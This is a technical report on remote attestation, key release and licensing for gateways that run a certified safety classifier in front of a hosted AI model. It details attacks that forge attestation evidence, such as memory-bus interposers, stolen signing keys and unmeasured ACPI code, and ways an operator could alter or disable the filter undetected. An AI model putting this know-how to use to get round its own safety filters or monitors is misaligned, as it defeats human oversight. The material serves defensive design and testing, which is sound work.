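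The emergency department's gateway was switched off while the vendor updated the fleet. It needs version 4.3 to pass, so it has to be able to reach the update server while the model service rejects it. The update server should therefore require only a valid device certificate. If the server applied all ten checks, the gateway could never download the version it needs.

This case also shows a drawback of floating seats. While the emergency department installs its update, the clinic could take the free seat, and the emergency department would be locked out after doing what the company had asked. A hospital is better off with seats assigned to named devices.

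### Refusing service or withholding a key

For this hospital, refusing service is enough to enforce the decision. The large model runs in the company's data centre, so a gateway that fails the check gets no answers from it, whatever the gateway's administrator does.

If the hospital ran the large model on its own servers, the company would have no service to refuse. It could still withhold a key. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the standard uses of attestation: a manufacturer keeps a machine learning model encrypted on the customer's device and releases the decryption key only after the device passes. The service that holds the key is a key broker. The exchange usually runs as follows:

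1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, sends them to the customer and gives the key and a release policy to the broker.
2. A program in a TEE on the customer's server asks the broker for a nonce and generates a temporary key pair.
3. The TEE produces evidence that covers the nonce, the program and the temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the evidence against its policy and encrypts the model key to the temporary public key.
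5. The program decrypts the model key and then the weights, inside protected memory.

Somebody who relays another machine's evidence gets a package they cannot open, because the temporary private key never leaves the genuine machine.

The vendor should encrypt the large model's weights, and the broker should release the key only to a server that also runs a certified classifier in front of the model. A missing licence then prevents the large model from running. If the vendor encrypted the classifier instead, since that is the licensed product, a lapsed licence could stop the classifier and leave the hospital with a large model and no filter.

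Key brokers for AI workloads already exist. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a broker that releases a model's key into protected memory after remote attestation. According to the paper, the design does not cover flaws in the application itself, and whoever runs the machines can still stop a workload or refuse to start it. NVIDIA's documentation for Trustee, an open-source broker, describes a default that denies any client without valid evidence from a TEE. That default alone does not require any particular software, so a company using Trustee has to add a rule that lists the measurements it accepts.

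That rule can be hard to write. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of building such a system, explains that launch measurements miss containers, the packages in which many servers run their programs, because containers start later. Two programs on one server can therefore present the same attestation, and either could fetch the other's secret. The vendor had to add a separate identity for each workload. Its system also refuses the key to the right program if the start-up arguments are different, so it would catch a change to the blocking score on the command line.

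### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an attempt to standardise the release policy. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published it as a preview, and the company's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explained it in September 2026 in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may decrypt them, along with the hardware evidence that software must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, so a customer cannot substitute their own manifest, even one with valid signatures.

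In a small demonstration by Siddique, a request with the approved measurement got the key, and a request with a different one was refused with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". This is step 8 of the procedure above, and the reason is specific enough to act on.

The demonstration used invented evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested only the logic. The project's 91 test cases have the same limit because they use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers, but no outside group seems to have confirmed this. A buyer should repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

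Renewal is the most useful part of WCM for a licence because it lets the licence end without anyone visiting the machine. The program must renew its authorisation at set intervals or else stop serving and erase the key. However, the program itself has to carry out the erasure. Siddique concedes that a change of state in the reference software does not prove that the key has left memory on a production machine. He also notes that attestation does not remove any function the approved program has for exporting the weights. Help Net Security describes a more serious limit, which is that a signature made with a key an attacker has extracted from the hardware looks the same as a legitimate one.

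Withholding a key is pointless if the weights are already public. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that a model provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once customers hold the weights (reported in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A hospital that downloads an open model can run it without any classifier, and no licence server will detect this.

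### Licences in the chip

Some researchers in AI governance have proposed moving the licence check into AI chips, mainly to enforce export controls. In a typical proposal, each chip holds the public key of a licensing authority, a unique identifier and a counter of the work it has done. The authority signs a licence for that identifier and a set amount of work. When the chip has used up its allowance, it slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The chip can check the signature and its counter without a network connection.

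Such a chip would enforce a seat licence better than the hosting company can, because even a determined administrator would have to defeat the chip itself. But it addresses only the last of the ten questions. A licensed chip will still run an altered classifier unless the licence also depends on measurements. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip. A billing error might also stop a hospital's hardware, including the part that runs the classifier.

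For a classifier, ordinary attestation with a licence record seems sufficient. Chip licensing makes more sense when the goal is to control the hardware itself and the owner may never connect it to anything.

### How long a pass stays true

Evidence describes a device at the moment it signs. Birkholz and colleagues note that the device or the policy can change immediately afterwards, and that a designer can only narrow the gap. For the gateway, the main question is how long it can keep using a version that the certifier has just withdrawn.

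Suppose the verifier's copy of the registry is valid for six hours, its results for one hour, and the company lets connections run for 12 hours. In the worst case, events run like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The verifier downloads the registry list |
| 00:01 | The certifier withdraws version 4.2, and a network fault blocks further downloads |
| 05:59 | The verifier, still using the old list, issues a good result for a gateway with 4.2 |
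| 06:58 | The gateway uses that result to open a connection |
| 18:58 | The company closes the connection |

Each of the three limits looked reasonable by itself, but their delays add up, so the gateway has used the withdrawn version for almost 6 + 1 + 12 = 19 hours.

The longest of the three is the easiest to remove. Birkholz and colleagues advise a service to compare the time of each operation with the expiry time of the result, and not only when the connection opens:

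t_request < t_expiry

If a result expires at 10:00, a question sent from the wards at 10:05 has to wait until the gateway has attested again, even though the connection is still open.

| Arrangement | Longest use of a withdrawn version |
|---|---|
| 12-hour connections, expiry checked only at the start | 6 + 1 + 12 = 19 hours |
| One-hour connections, expiry checked only at the start | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 hours |
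| Expiry checked at every request | 6 + 1 = 7 hours |
| The same, with 15-minute results | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| The same, with downloads working every hour | 1 hour 15 minutes |

A result that includes the connection's binder can't be used to open a later connection, so the gap between 05:59 and 06:58 arises only with fallback results that name only the gateway's key. In an emergency, the certifier should also be able to notify the verifier directly, so the company can close the affected connections within minutes. The figures in the table apply if that notification fails.

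If 10,000 gateways each attest every 15 minutes, the verifier receives about 11 reports a second, which is a light load for a single processor core.

#### Changes on the gateway

Repeated attestation also catches files that the gateway loads after its first report, provided the loader measures them. If an administrator loads an altered policy file at 09:01 and the next report is due at 09:15, the classifier uses the wrong settings for 14 minutes. Restoring the old file does not hide the change, because only a restart clears the register. A restart breaks the connection and increments the TPM's restart counter.

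Repeated reports will not reveal a change that nothing measures, such as an edit to the classifier's memory. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format meant to record which policies software enforced while it ran. Such a record could show what happened between two reports, but an altered program could also write a false one.

#### Clocks, nonces and epochs

Timestamps are the simplest way for the company to judge the age of a message, but both sides need clocks they can trust, and many TEEs have to rely on a clock outside the protected area. A nonce needs no clock on the device, but it requires an extra exchange of messages for every report.

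The third way is an epoch ID, a value that a distributor sends to every device and verifier at intervals. All 10,000 gateways can put the same value in their reports instead of each waiting for its own nonce. However, whoever controls the network can delay the values, and a verifier stuck in an old epoch will accept old evidence as new. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that this attack can't be prevented even if the values are signed.

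The gateway has a working connection, so it should use nonces. Timestamps are good enough for the verifier's results, which travel between servers whose clocks the company can keep synchronized. If those clocks may differ by up to two minutes, the company should treat a result as expired two minutes early.

### When the registry is out of reach

Eventually the registry will be unavailable for longer than the verifier's copy stays valid. The company can then fail open, admitting gateways it cannot fully check, or fail closed, refusing them, but neither is right for a component that protects people.

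| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the wards | They keep the model | They lose the model |
| Gateway with a withdrawn version | Keeps working until the registry returns | Stops |
| Gateway with an unregistered classifier | Gets in | Stops |
| What an attacker gains by blocking the registry | Time to use a bad version | A way to cut off every hospital |

An accidental outage rarely coincides with a withdrawal. If the certifier withdraws a version without warning twice a year, the chance that this happens during a given six-hour outage is about 2 × 6 / 8,760, or 0.14 per cent. Refusing devices during an outage, however, affects every ward every time. The calculation does not apply to deliberate outages, since an attacker would pick the day of a withdrawal. In the background-check arrangement, the hospital's administrator cannot easily cause such an outage, because the verifier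 downloads the registry over the company's network and not the hospital's.

A limited grace period is better than either extreme. Losing the registry affects only steps 8 and 9, so the verifier can still check the signature, the binder, the debug state and the firmware. The company could then apply these rules:

- It admits a gateway only if that gateway passed all ten checks within the last 24 hours and still reports the same digests.
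- The grace period applies to `could-not-check` and never to a refusal. If the last registry copy showed a version as withdrawn, the version stays withdrawn.
- The company runs a certified copy of the classifier on its own servers and passes every message through it until the registry returns.
- After 24 hours the company refuses everyone, having warned the hospitals several hours before.

The third rule uses some computing power, but it means that a gateway with a bad version is no longer the only filter. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar but more general suggestion that a system nobody can verify may get reduced access instead of none.

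Hospitals should also plan for losing access. A nurse who loses a chatbot can look up a dose in a reference book, but if the AI system adjusts an infusion pump, the safe response is to hand control to a nurse and keep the pump running. Failing closed should mean that the AI stops acting, and someone has to design what replaces it.

The rule for licences should be more lenient than the rule for certification. An expired licence doesn't make the classifier more dangerous, so the 14-day grace period in the record costs the vendor a little money without reducing safety. If the company's licence database is down, the company should admit the gateway and settle any licence fees later.

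Products built to protect intellectual property make the opposite choice. WCM requires a program to stop serving if it misses its renewal, which is sensible for a model builder worried about theft. A vendor that adopts WCM for a hospital should set the renewal interval longer than the longest outage it expects.

The same caution applies to hardware watchdogs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer in protected hardware that restarts a device if fresh attestation results stop arriving, which defends against malware that blocks updates. If the verifier went down, the hospital's gateways would all restart together, and probably keep restarting, unless the timer allowed for the grace period.

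### Acceptance tests

The company should test the procedure before it goes live and after every change to the servers, the verifier or the policy. Each test starts with a gateway that passes and changes one thing. Testers should check the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. If a tester replays an old report from a gateway whose certificate has also expired, the company refuses the gateway at step 1, and the test doesn't show whether the freshness check works.

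Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a similar gate earlier in the chain, which checks attestations before a model or package enters a trusted environment. The vendor could also run the altered-file tests there, before a release reaches any hospital.

| Test | What the tester does | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal connection | Connects a certified, licensed gateway | Admit |
| Altered file | Raises the blocking score in the policy file and restarts | `unknown-software` |
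| Altered file, edited log | Does the same, then puts the certified hash back in the event log | `unknown-software` |
| Replayed evidence | Sends a report that the gateway made yesterday | `stale-evidence` |
| Another machine's evidence | Sends the main building's report over the emergency department's connection | `untrusted-evidence`, because the attestation key is not the one in the device record |
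| Evidence from another connection | Opens two connections from one gateway and swaps their reports | `wrong-connection` |
| Missing binder | Sends a report with an empty binder, then one with none | `wrong-connection` both times |
| Debugging | Starts the classifier's virtual machine with debugging allowed | `debug-enabled` |
| Withdrawn version | Connects with version 4.2 after its withdrawal | `version-withdrawn` |
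| Expired licence | Sets the end of the term to 15 days ago | `licence-expired` |
| Cloned disk | Starts a copy of the gateway on other hardware | `unknown-device` |
| Resumed session | Copies a session ticket to a laptop without the device key | No resumption; the full handshake fails with `unknown-device` |
| Expired result | Sends a question on an open connection after the result has expired | No answer until the gateway attests again |
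| Registry outage | Blocks the registry until the list expires, then connects one gateway that passed yesterday and one new gateway | Admit the first; refuse the second with `could-not-check` |

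## How false evidence gets accepted

Most of the ten checks depend on the key that signs the evidence. An attacker who has copied that key and can also use the device key, as the hospital's administrator can, will pass them from a laptop that runs no classifier. The verifier can also accept false evidence when the signing key is safe, either because an attacker has made the part of the machine that does the measuring record false values or because the verifier has skipped a check.

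### Listening to the memory bus

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. Somebody who opens the server can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot and record the traffic. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers showed that this traffic is still quite useful to an attacker despite the encryption.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the problem to the way server processors encrypt memory:

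C = E(K, address, data)

Here K is the encryption key and C is the ciphertext, the scrambled data on the wires. C depends only on K, the data and the address, so the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt C but can tell when a value recurs at an address.

That was enough for Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, to recover a signing key. To make a signature, a program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number k, which it uses only once. It first writes a table of multiples to memory, then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 fetches. The observer records the ciphertext of each entry as the program writes the table, matches every later fetch to an entry, and so learns k. The private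 key d follows from the signature:

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

The numbers r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, and n is a published constant of the curve, so one signature is enough.

The researchers recovered Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which is unique to each processor and certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. (SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.) With this key they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on a machine without TEE protection. The processor they attacked had all its security updates, and Intel's attestation data rated it "UpToDate", the highest status.

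| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interposer does | Records memory traffic | Makes two addresses lead to one memory location | Records memory traffic |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Keys within reach | Intel's SGX attestation key | Intel's SGX attestation keys | Intel's certification key for SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |

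The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the one for WireTap from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier research put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. They assembled theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the attack times as under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. These times exclude preparation. The TEE.fail group also had to work out which memory module holds which address and modify the operating system, although others could reuse that work. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

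AMD's processors fared somewhat better. On a Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai points out that SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. An attacker who steals only a TLS key from an AMD machine cannot forge the machine's attestation report, but can use the key for a relay attack on a weakly bound connection.

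The researchers forged the Intel part of the evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to break NVIDIA's GPU. The software that checked the two reports accepted them, while the AI workload ran without protection.

### Why no patch is coming

Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside what their products are meant to protect against. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against someone with physical access, so it would not issue CVEs. Intel's 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that position and lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said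 the company planned no mitigations.

Intel recommends using the memory mode with cryptographic integrity protection on recent Xeon processors, which gives additional protection against attacks that manipulate memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. This mode does not stop an interposer that only records traffic, which is enough for the TEE.fail attack.

A real fix requires changing the circuit that encrypts memory, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot do that. Intel's older SGX design for desktop processors mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was encrypted. That design could protect only 512 MB, while the server design protects up to 1 TB. Programs can disguise their own data in software, but The Hacker News expects that to be expensive.

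A gateway with Intel TDX is therefore still worth buying, but it protects against less than its marketing may suggest. It stops an administrator who attacks only through software, but one with a soldering iron, the right training and a few hours can extract the attestation key. No firmware update will make verifiers reject forged reports signed with that key.

### Flaws that a version number can catch

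Software flaws are easier to deal with. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) described an early case in which a malicious operating system read protected memory by exploiting the way the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The researchers extracted a sealing key from Intel's signing program and used it to decrypt the stored attestation key, without opening the machine.

Chip makers respond to such flaws by releasing new firmware with a higher security version number. Intel's signing key, like AMD's, also changes with the version. Suppose a thief uses a flaw in version 7 to steal the key, and version 8 fixes the flaw. The stolen key is still valid, but its certificate is for version 7, and the thief cannot calculate the key for version 8. Once the company requires version 8 or higher, it will reject evidence signed with the stolen key.

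A verifier can accept false evidence from vulnerable firmware until the minimum accepted version goes up. Automata's *DCAP*, a vendor's guide to Intel's verification method, includes a step in which the verifier compares Intel's published status for a combination of firmware versions with its own policy. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, vulnerable platforms in 2022 kept a "trusted" status for months after researchers had published the flaws. A company that relies entirely on the chip maker's status accepts that delay. It can instead set its own minimum and give old firmware an end date, as it would a deprecated classifier, and bring that date forward if somebody publishes a working attack.

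Checking version numbers also helps against some physical attacks. BadRAM, from 2024, used about $10 of equipment against AMD's TEE, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD have since released software fixes, so a verifier can use the version number to check whether a machine is patched. The same team then built Battering RAM to get around the fixes. Its interposer changes the memory layout while the machine is running, according to the abstract of TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), so a fully updated machine that reports its version truthfully is still vulnerable.

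Fixing some flaws requires changing the program inside the TEE. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses a paper in which a malicious host infers a protected virtual machine's secrets by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel advises writing the program so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This fix changes a gateway's program digest but not its firmware version, so the company has to enforce it by withdrawing the old build in the registry.

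#### Code that arrives in a hardware description

BadAML, presented in full in 2025, shows how a machine can run foreign code while every hash is correct. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables that describe the hardware. These tables may contain small programs, which the kernel runs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory. If the launch measurement leaves out the tables, a malicious host can run its own code inside the protected area without changing the evidence.

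The Ritual employee's essay reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. Intel's standard TDX firmware can record the tables in a TDX register. But the verifier also needs reference values to compare them with, and the essay found that Google Cloud published none that it had signed. The hospital's gateway vendor controls the hardware model and can fix the tables in advance, so their hashes belong in the registry with the firmware hashes.

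| Cause | What the attacker needs | How the verifier can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Processor flaw with a firmware fix (SgxPectre, BadRAM) | Control of the operating system for SgxPectre, brief physical access for BadRAM | Refuse old security versions |
| Data leak with a software fix (TDXRay) | Control of the host | Refuse old program digests |
| Unmeasured start-up code (BadAML) | Control of the host | Require measurements of the tables |
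| Bus interposer (WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail) | The opened machine | None from the evidence alone |

### TPMs and the wires around them

A gateway that relies on a TPM has different weaknesses. The chip flaws of August 2026 let an administrator enrol a key from outside the chip, but an earlier attack, TPM-Fail, targeted the signing key itself. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues published it in 2020, and Sakurai cites it as an attack that requires no physical access. Some TPMs took slightly different times to sign depending on the secret number k. An attacker who collects enough of these timings can work out the private key with the same equation that exposes Intel's key. The chip's certificate stays valid because the chip is genuine. A firmware minimum helps here too, provided the company identifies the affected chips from their enrolment records.

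An attacker with physical access has an easier option than stealing the key. On many servers the TPM is a separate chip, and the processor sends it measurements over wires on the circuit board. The TPM cannot verify where a measurement came from. An attacker who controls those wires can make it record the certified hashes, which are public because the registry lists them, while the processor runs something else. The TPM then signs an accurate record of the hashes it received. Some processors have a built-in TPM, which removes the exposed wires but depends on the processor's firmware.

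The TPM's key never leaves the chip, so each false report needs that particular chip. This limits the damage compared with a stolen Intel certification key, which can sign reports on any number of laptops at once.

### Verifiers that accept too much

The NVIDIA case in TEE.fail is also a documented verification failure. Chuang and colleagues were testing dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running software containers in Intel TDX. The GPU report they borrowed was real and recent, but nothing tied that GPU to the computer that presented the report. Nesting one report inside the other does not solve this if the attacker has the key for the outer signature. The hosting company can solve it by recording the identity of each gateway's GPU at enrolment and refusing any other.

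WireTap describes a more basic gap in Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines share an encryption secret. The network admitted any machine whose evidence passed its checks, so the researchers joined its test network with a forged report and received the secret. They recommended requiring separate permission to join. For the hospital gateway, the device certificate and purchase list provide that permission.

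A verifier can also trust the wrong root. Sakurai had no Arm server with a working TEE for his tests, so he used a key from an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, as is normal in development. But if the emulator's root key is still on a verifier's list of trusted roots when the system goes live, any laptop can produce evidence that passes the signature check. The company should keep test roots on a separate verifier and add an acceptance test that requires evidence from an emulator to come back as `untrusted-evidence`.

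Two further mistakes can start in the specifications. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, objects to a passage in RFC 9334 that allows a device to send unsigned evidence over a protected connection. TLS stops outsiders from changing the evidence, but the hospital's administrator is at one end of the connection and could write anything. Sardar also criticises the statement in RFC 9711 that a nonce "usually" comes from outside the device. A device that chooses its own nonces can prepare a report while it runs certified software and send it after the software has been changed.

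Finally, an attacker may take over the verifier. Intel's guide to its appraisal software warns that a malicious user on an unprotected machine could modify the key that signs the results. An attacker who controls that key needs no evidence, because the model service acts on the result. Intel suggests running the software in a protected virtual machine. If the hosting company runs its verifier on its own servers, away from any hospital, the protected machine mainly guards against the company's own staff.

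Sardar argues that using several verifiers makes things worse, because one broken verifier breaks the whole system. This is true if one verifier judges the processor and another the GPU, since a false result about either is enough to admit a bad machine. But if two separately managed verifiers judge the same report and the service requires both to agree, the attacker would have to control both. The drawback is that the hospital would then depend on two services staying up.

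### Proving who runs the machine

Since nobody can patch the bus attacks, cloud customers have started asking where a machine is. An interposer is a much bigger threat in a stranger's basement than in a data centre with guards and cameras, but ordinary attestation does not show which of these places a machine is in. The Ritual employee's essay describes downloading the firmware that Google publishes for its protected virtual machines and starting it at home on a TDX machine. The resulting evidence looks the same as Google's, because Google does not sign a statement that the processor is in its building.

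Several schemes add a signed statement of which organisation owns the processor. In TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the permanent identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it with its own CA. The verifier checks the evidence as usual, then compares the processor identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. If somebody presents a report from another machine, the identifiers differ. A report forged with a stolen key also fails, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from.

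The IETF draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's endorsement as a signed CoRIM file that links one processor identifier to a named owner, preferably identified by an internet domain name. The verifier must pass on the owner's name but must not let it affect its own decision. The model service therefore has to check the name against a list of accepted owners. If it checked only that verification passed, it would admit a machine belonging to anyone whose signature the verifier accepts.

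AMD supplies cloud providers with a signing key called the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), so a report signed with it identifies the provider. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) identifies the provider through a TPM instead. The TEE's report authenticates a TPM key on the same host, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is its own.

| | TEE Anchor | Intel POE | AMD VLEK | DCEA |
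|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine | Any organisation with its own CA | The owner, or somebody acting for it | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Where it works | Intel and AMD; Arm in emulation | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Machines with a real or virtual TPM |
| Reported time | About 5 ms to check | None given | None given | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM's quote, 550 ms for a physical one |
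| How to withdraw the statement | The organisation's revocation list | Expiry, or revoking the issuer's certificate | Not described by Sakurai | Not described by Sakurai |

The time figures come from Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor, and they measure different things. TEE Anchor's extra 5.2 milliseconds on TDX cover only checking, on top of an ordinary check of about 14 milliseconds, while the DCEA figures are for producing a TPM quote. Speed should not decide the choice in any case. If 10,000 gateways attest every 15 minutes, TEE Anchor's extra check would occupy about 6 per cent of one processor core, and taking half a second to produce a TPM quote every 15 minutes would add little load to a gateway.

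Revocation is a better basis for choosing between POEs and TEE Anchor. A POE has no revocation mechanism of its own, and Intel's tool makes it valid for five years by default. An owner who sells a server can perform a factory reset, which gives the processor a new identifier, so the old POE no longer matches any machine. An owner whose server has been stolen cannot do that, so Bronk and colleagues advise short lifetimes. TEE Anchor has a revocation list that takes effect as soon as the verifier has the new copy, and checking it added less than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests.

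The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Before adding a machine, its members may visit it, attach tamper-evident radio tags and vote. This is the only one of these arrangements in which someone other than the owner inspects the machine. Sakurai considers the process costly, which is fair for a cloud provider with thousands of servers.

### When the owner is the adversary

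All of these proofs assume that the named organisation is honest and keeps intruders away from its machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's servers. A government could also order a cloud provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell its customers. The Ritual employee's essay counts over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are US demands for records that come with a gag order. The essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, in which case a government could demand those too, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

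The assumption that the operator is trustworthy fails for equipment in the field, because the hospital owns the gateway and has a reason to cheat. If it signed a TEE Anchor certificate or a POE, it would be vouching for itself. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain products. These use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, but the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. One such developer responded to a 2025 timing attack by saying that its machines run at cloud providers it trusts (*T-time attack analysis*, 2025). The hosting company cannot say that about a machine room in the hospital.

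The company can still use the processor identifiers if the vendor reads each one before shipping and the company adds it to the device record. A key stolen from some other TDX server would then not work, and a key stolen from a gateway would work only under that gateway's name. Without the recorded identifiers, a single stolen key could produce reports for all 10,000 gateways. The company already has a purchase list, so it needs no new certificate scheme to record them.

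The remaining case is a hospital that takes the key from its own gateway. Its forged reports carry the right identifier, and the TPM in the cabinet supplies the right device key. All ten checks pass, on every connection, until somebody notices something outside the evidence. Because the large model runs in the company's data centre, the company does see every question that gets through, and it can run a sample through its own copy of the classifier. Suppose a disabled filter lets through ten questions a day that the certified version would have blocked, and the company rechecks 1 per cent of all questions at random. After 30 days the chance of having caught at least one is

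1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A single hit justifies a visit to the machine room. The company can also filter the model's answers before they leave its data centre, so a hospital that forges a report gains little.

This check does not work for a filter that removes patients' names before the text leaves the hospital, because the company would have to receive the names. It also does not work if the model runs on the hospital's servers. There, the key broker receives only evidence, and a forged report causes it to release the model's decryption key to a machine with no protection at all. Tamper-resistant cases, seals and unannounced inspections make forgery harder, and a contract can make it expensive. A vendor that could not tolerate a leak of its weights should keep them in its own data centre.

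## What a valid attestation says about safety

If nobody has stolen a signing key and the gateway passes all ten checks, the hosting company knows that the gateway has loaded the certified classifier, weights and policy file. It still doesn't know how many dangerous messages the classifier stops. Several research groups have built systems that attest to AI safety software or to its test results, and their figures show how large the gap between passing attestation and stopping dangerous messages can be.

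### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who offers a private AI agent as an online service, such as a Telegram chatbot. The developer claims that a public guardrail checks every answer. Users can't verify this, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

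The researchers' system uses Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers its cloud customers:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts it in an enclave, which measures the wrapper.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. A user sends a question, x. A proxy inside the enclave passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail, and the agent produces an answer, r.
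4. The enclave signs the wrapper's measurement together with d = H(x, r), where H is the hash function as before.
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, compares the two, recalculates d and checks Amazon's signature.

The user learns that the published guardrail handled this question and this answer, without ever seeing the agent.

To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times. The user's check caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the researchers assembled them correctly. No agent tried to get around the guardrail in any of the tests.

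The enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower. A check with Llama Guard 3, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, took 547 milliseconds in the enclave and 421 outside it, and writing an answer took 2.8 seconds in the enclave and 2.1 outside it. Times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Creating the proof took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.

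The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, but that is only about $140 a month against $8. A hospital whose gateway already needs a large server would pay proportionally much less extra.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot messages, Llama Guard caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 59 per cent of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Every one of its mistakes would have come with a valid proof, so Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

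Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service that the wrapper called over the internet. The measurement covers the code that makes the call but not the classifier's weights, so the user has to trust the service to run the right model.

### Attaching test results to a model

An attested benchmark supplies some of what Jin and colleagues' proof leaves out, because it ties a test score to particular weights. Normally the vendor doesn't want to give the tester its weights, and the tester doesn't want to give the vendor its questions, since the vendor could train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send their encrypted files to an enclave that neither controls.

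As in the key-broker exchange, the enclave attests to a temporary public key, and both sides encrypt their files to it. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a public log. When a user asks the model a question, a second enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the score.

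The prototype tested Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit it into the enclave's memory, the researchers shrank its weights to 4 bits. They compared it with the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
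| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their prices that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. They expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

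One design lets a vendor test a shrunken copy of a model and deploy the full model, with an attestation that one was derived from the other. Even if the attestation is valid, the two may behave differently. The GPU version scored 7.5 points higher on general knowledge, partly because of its settings. A certifier should therefore test exactly the files that the gateway will load.

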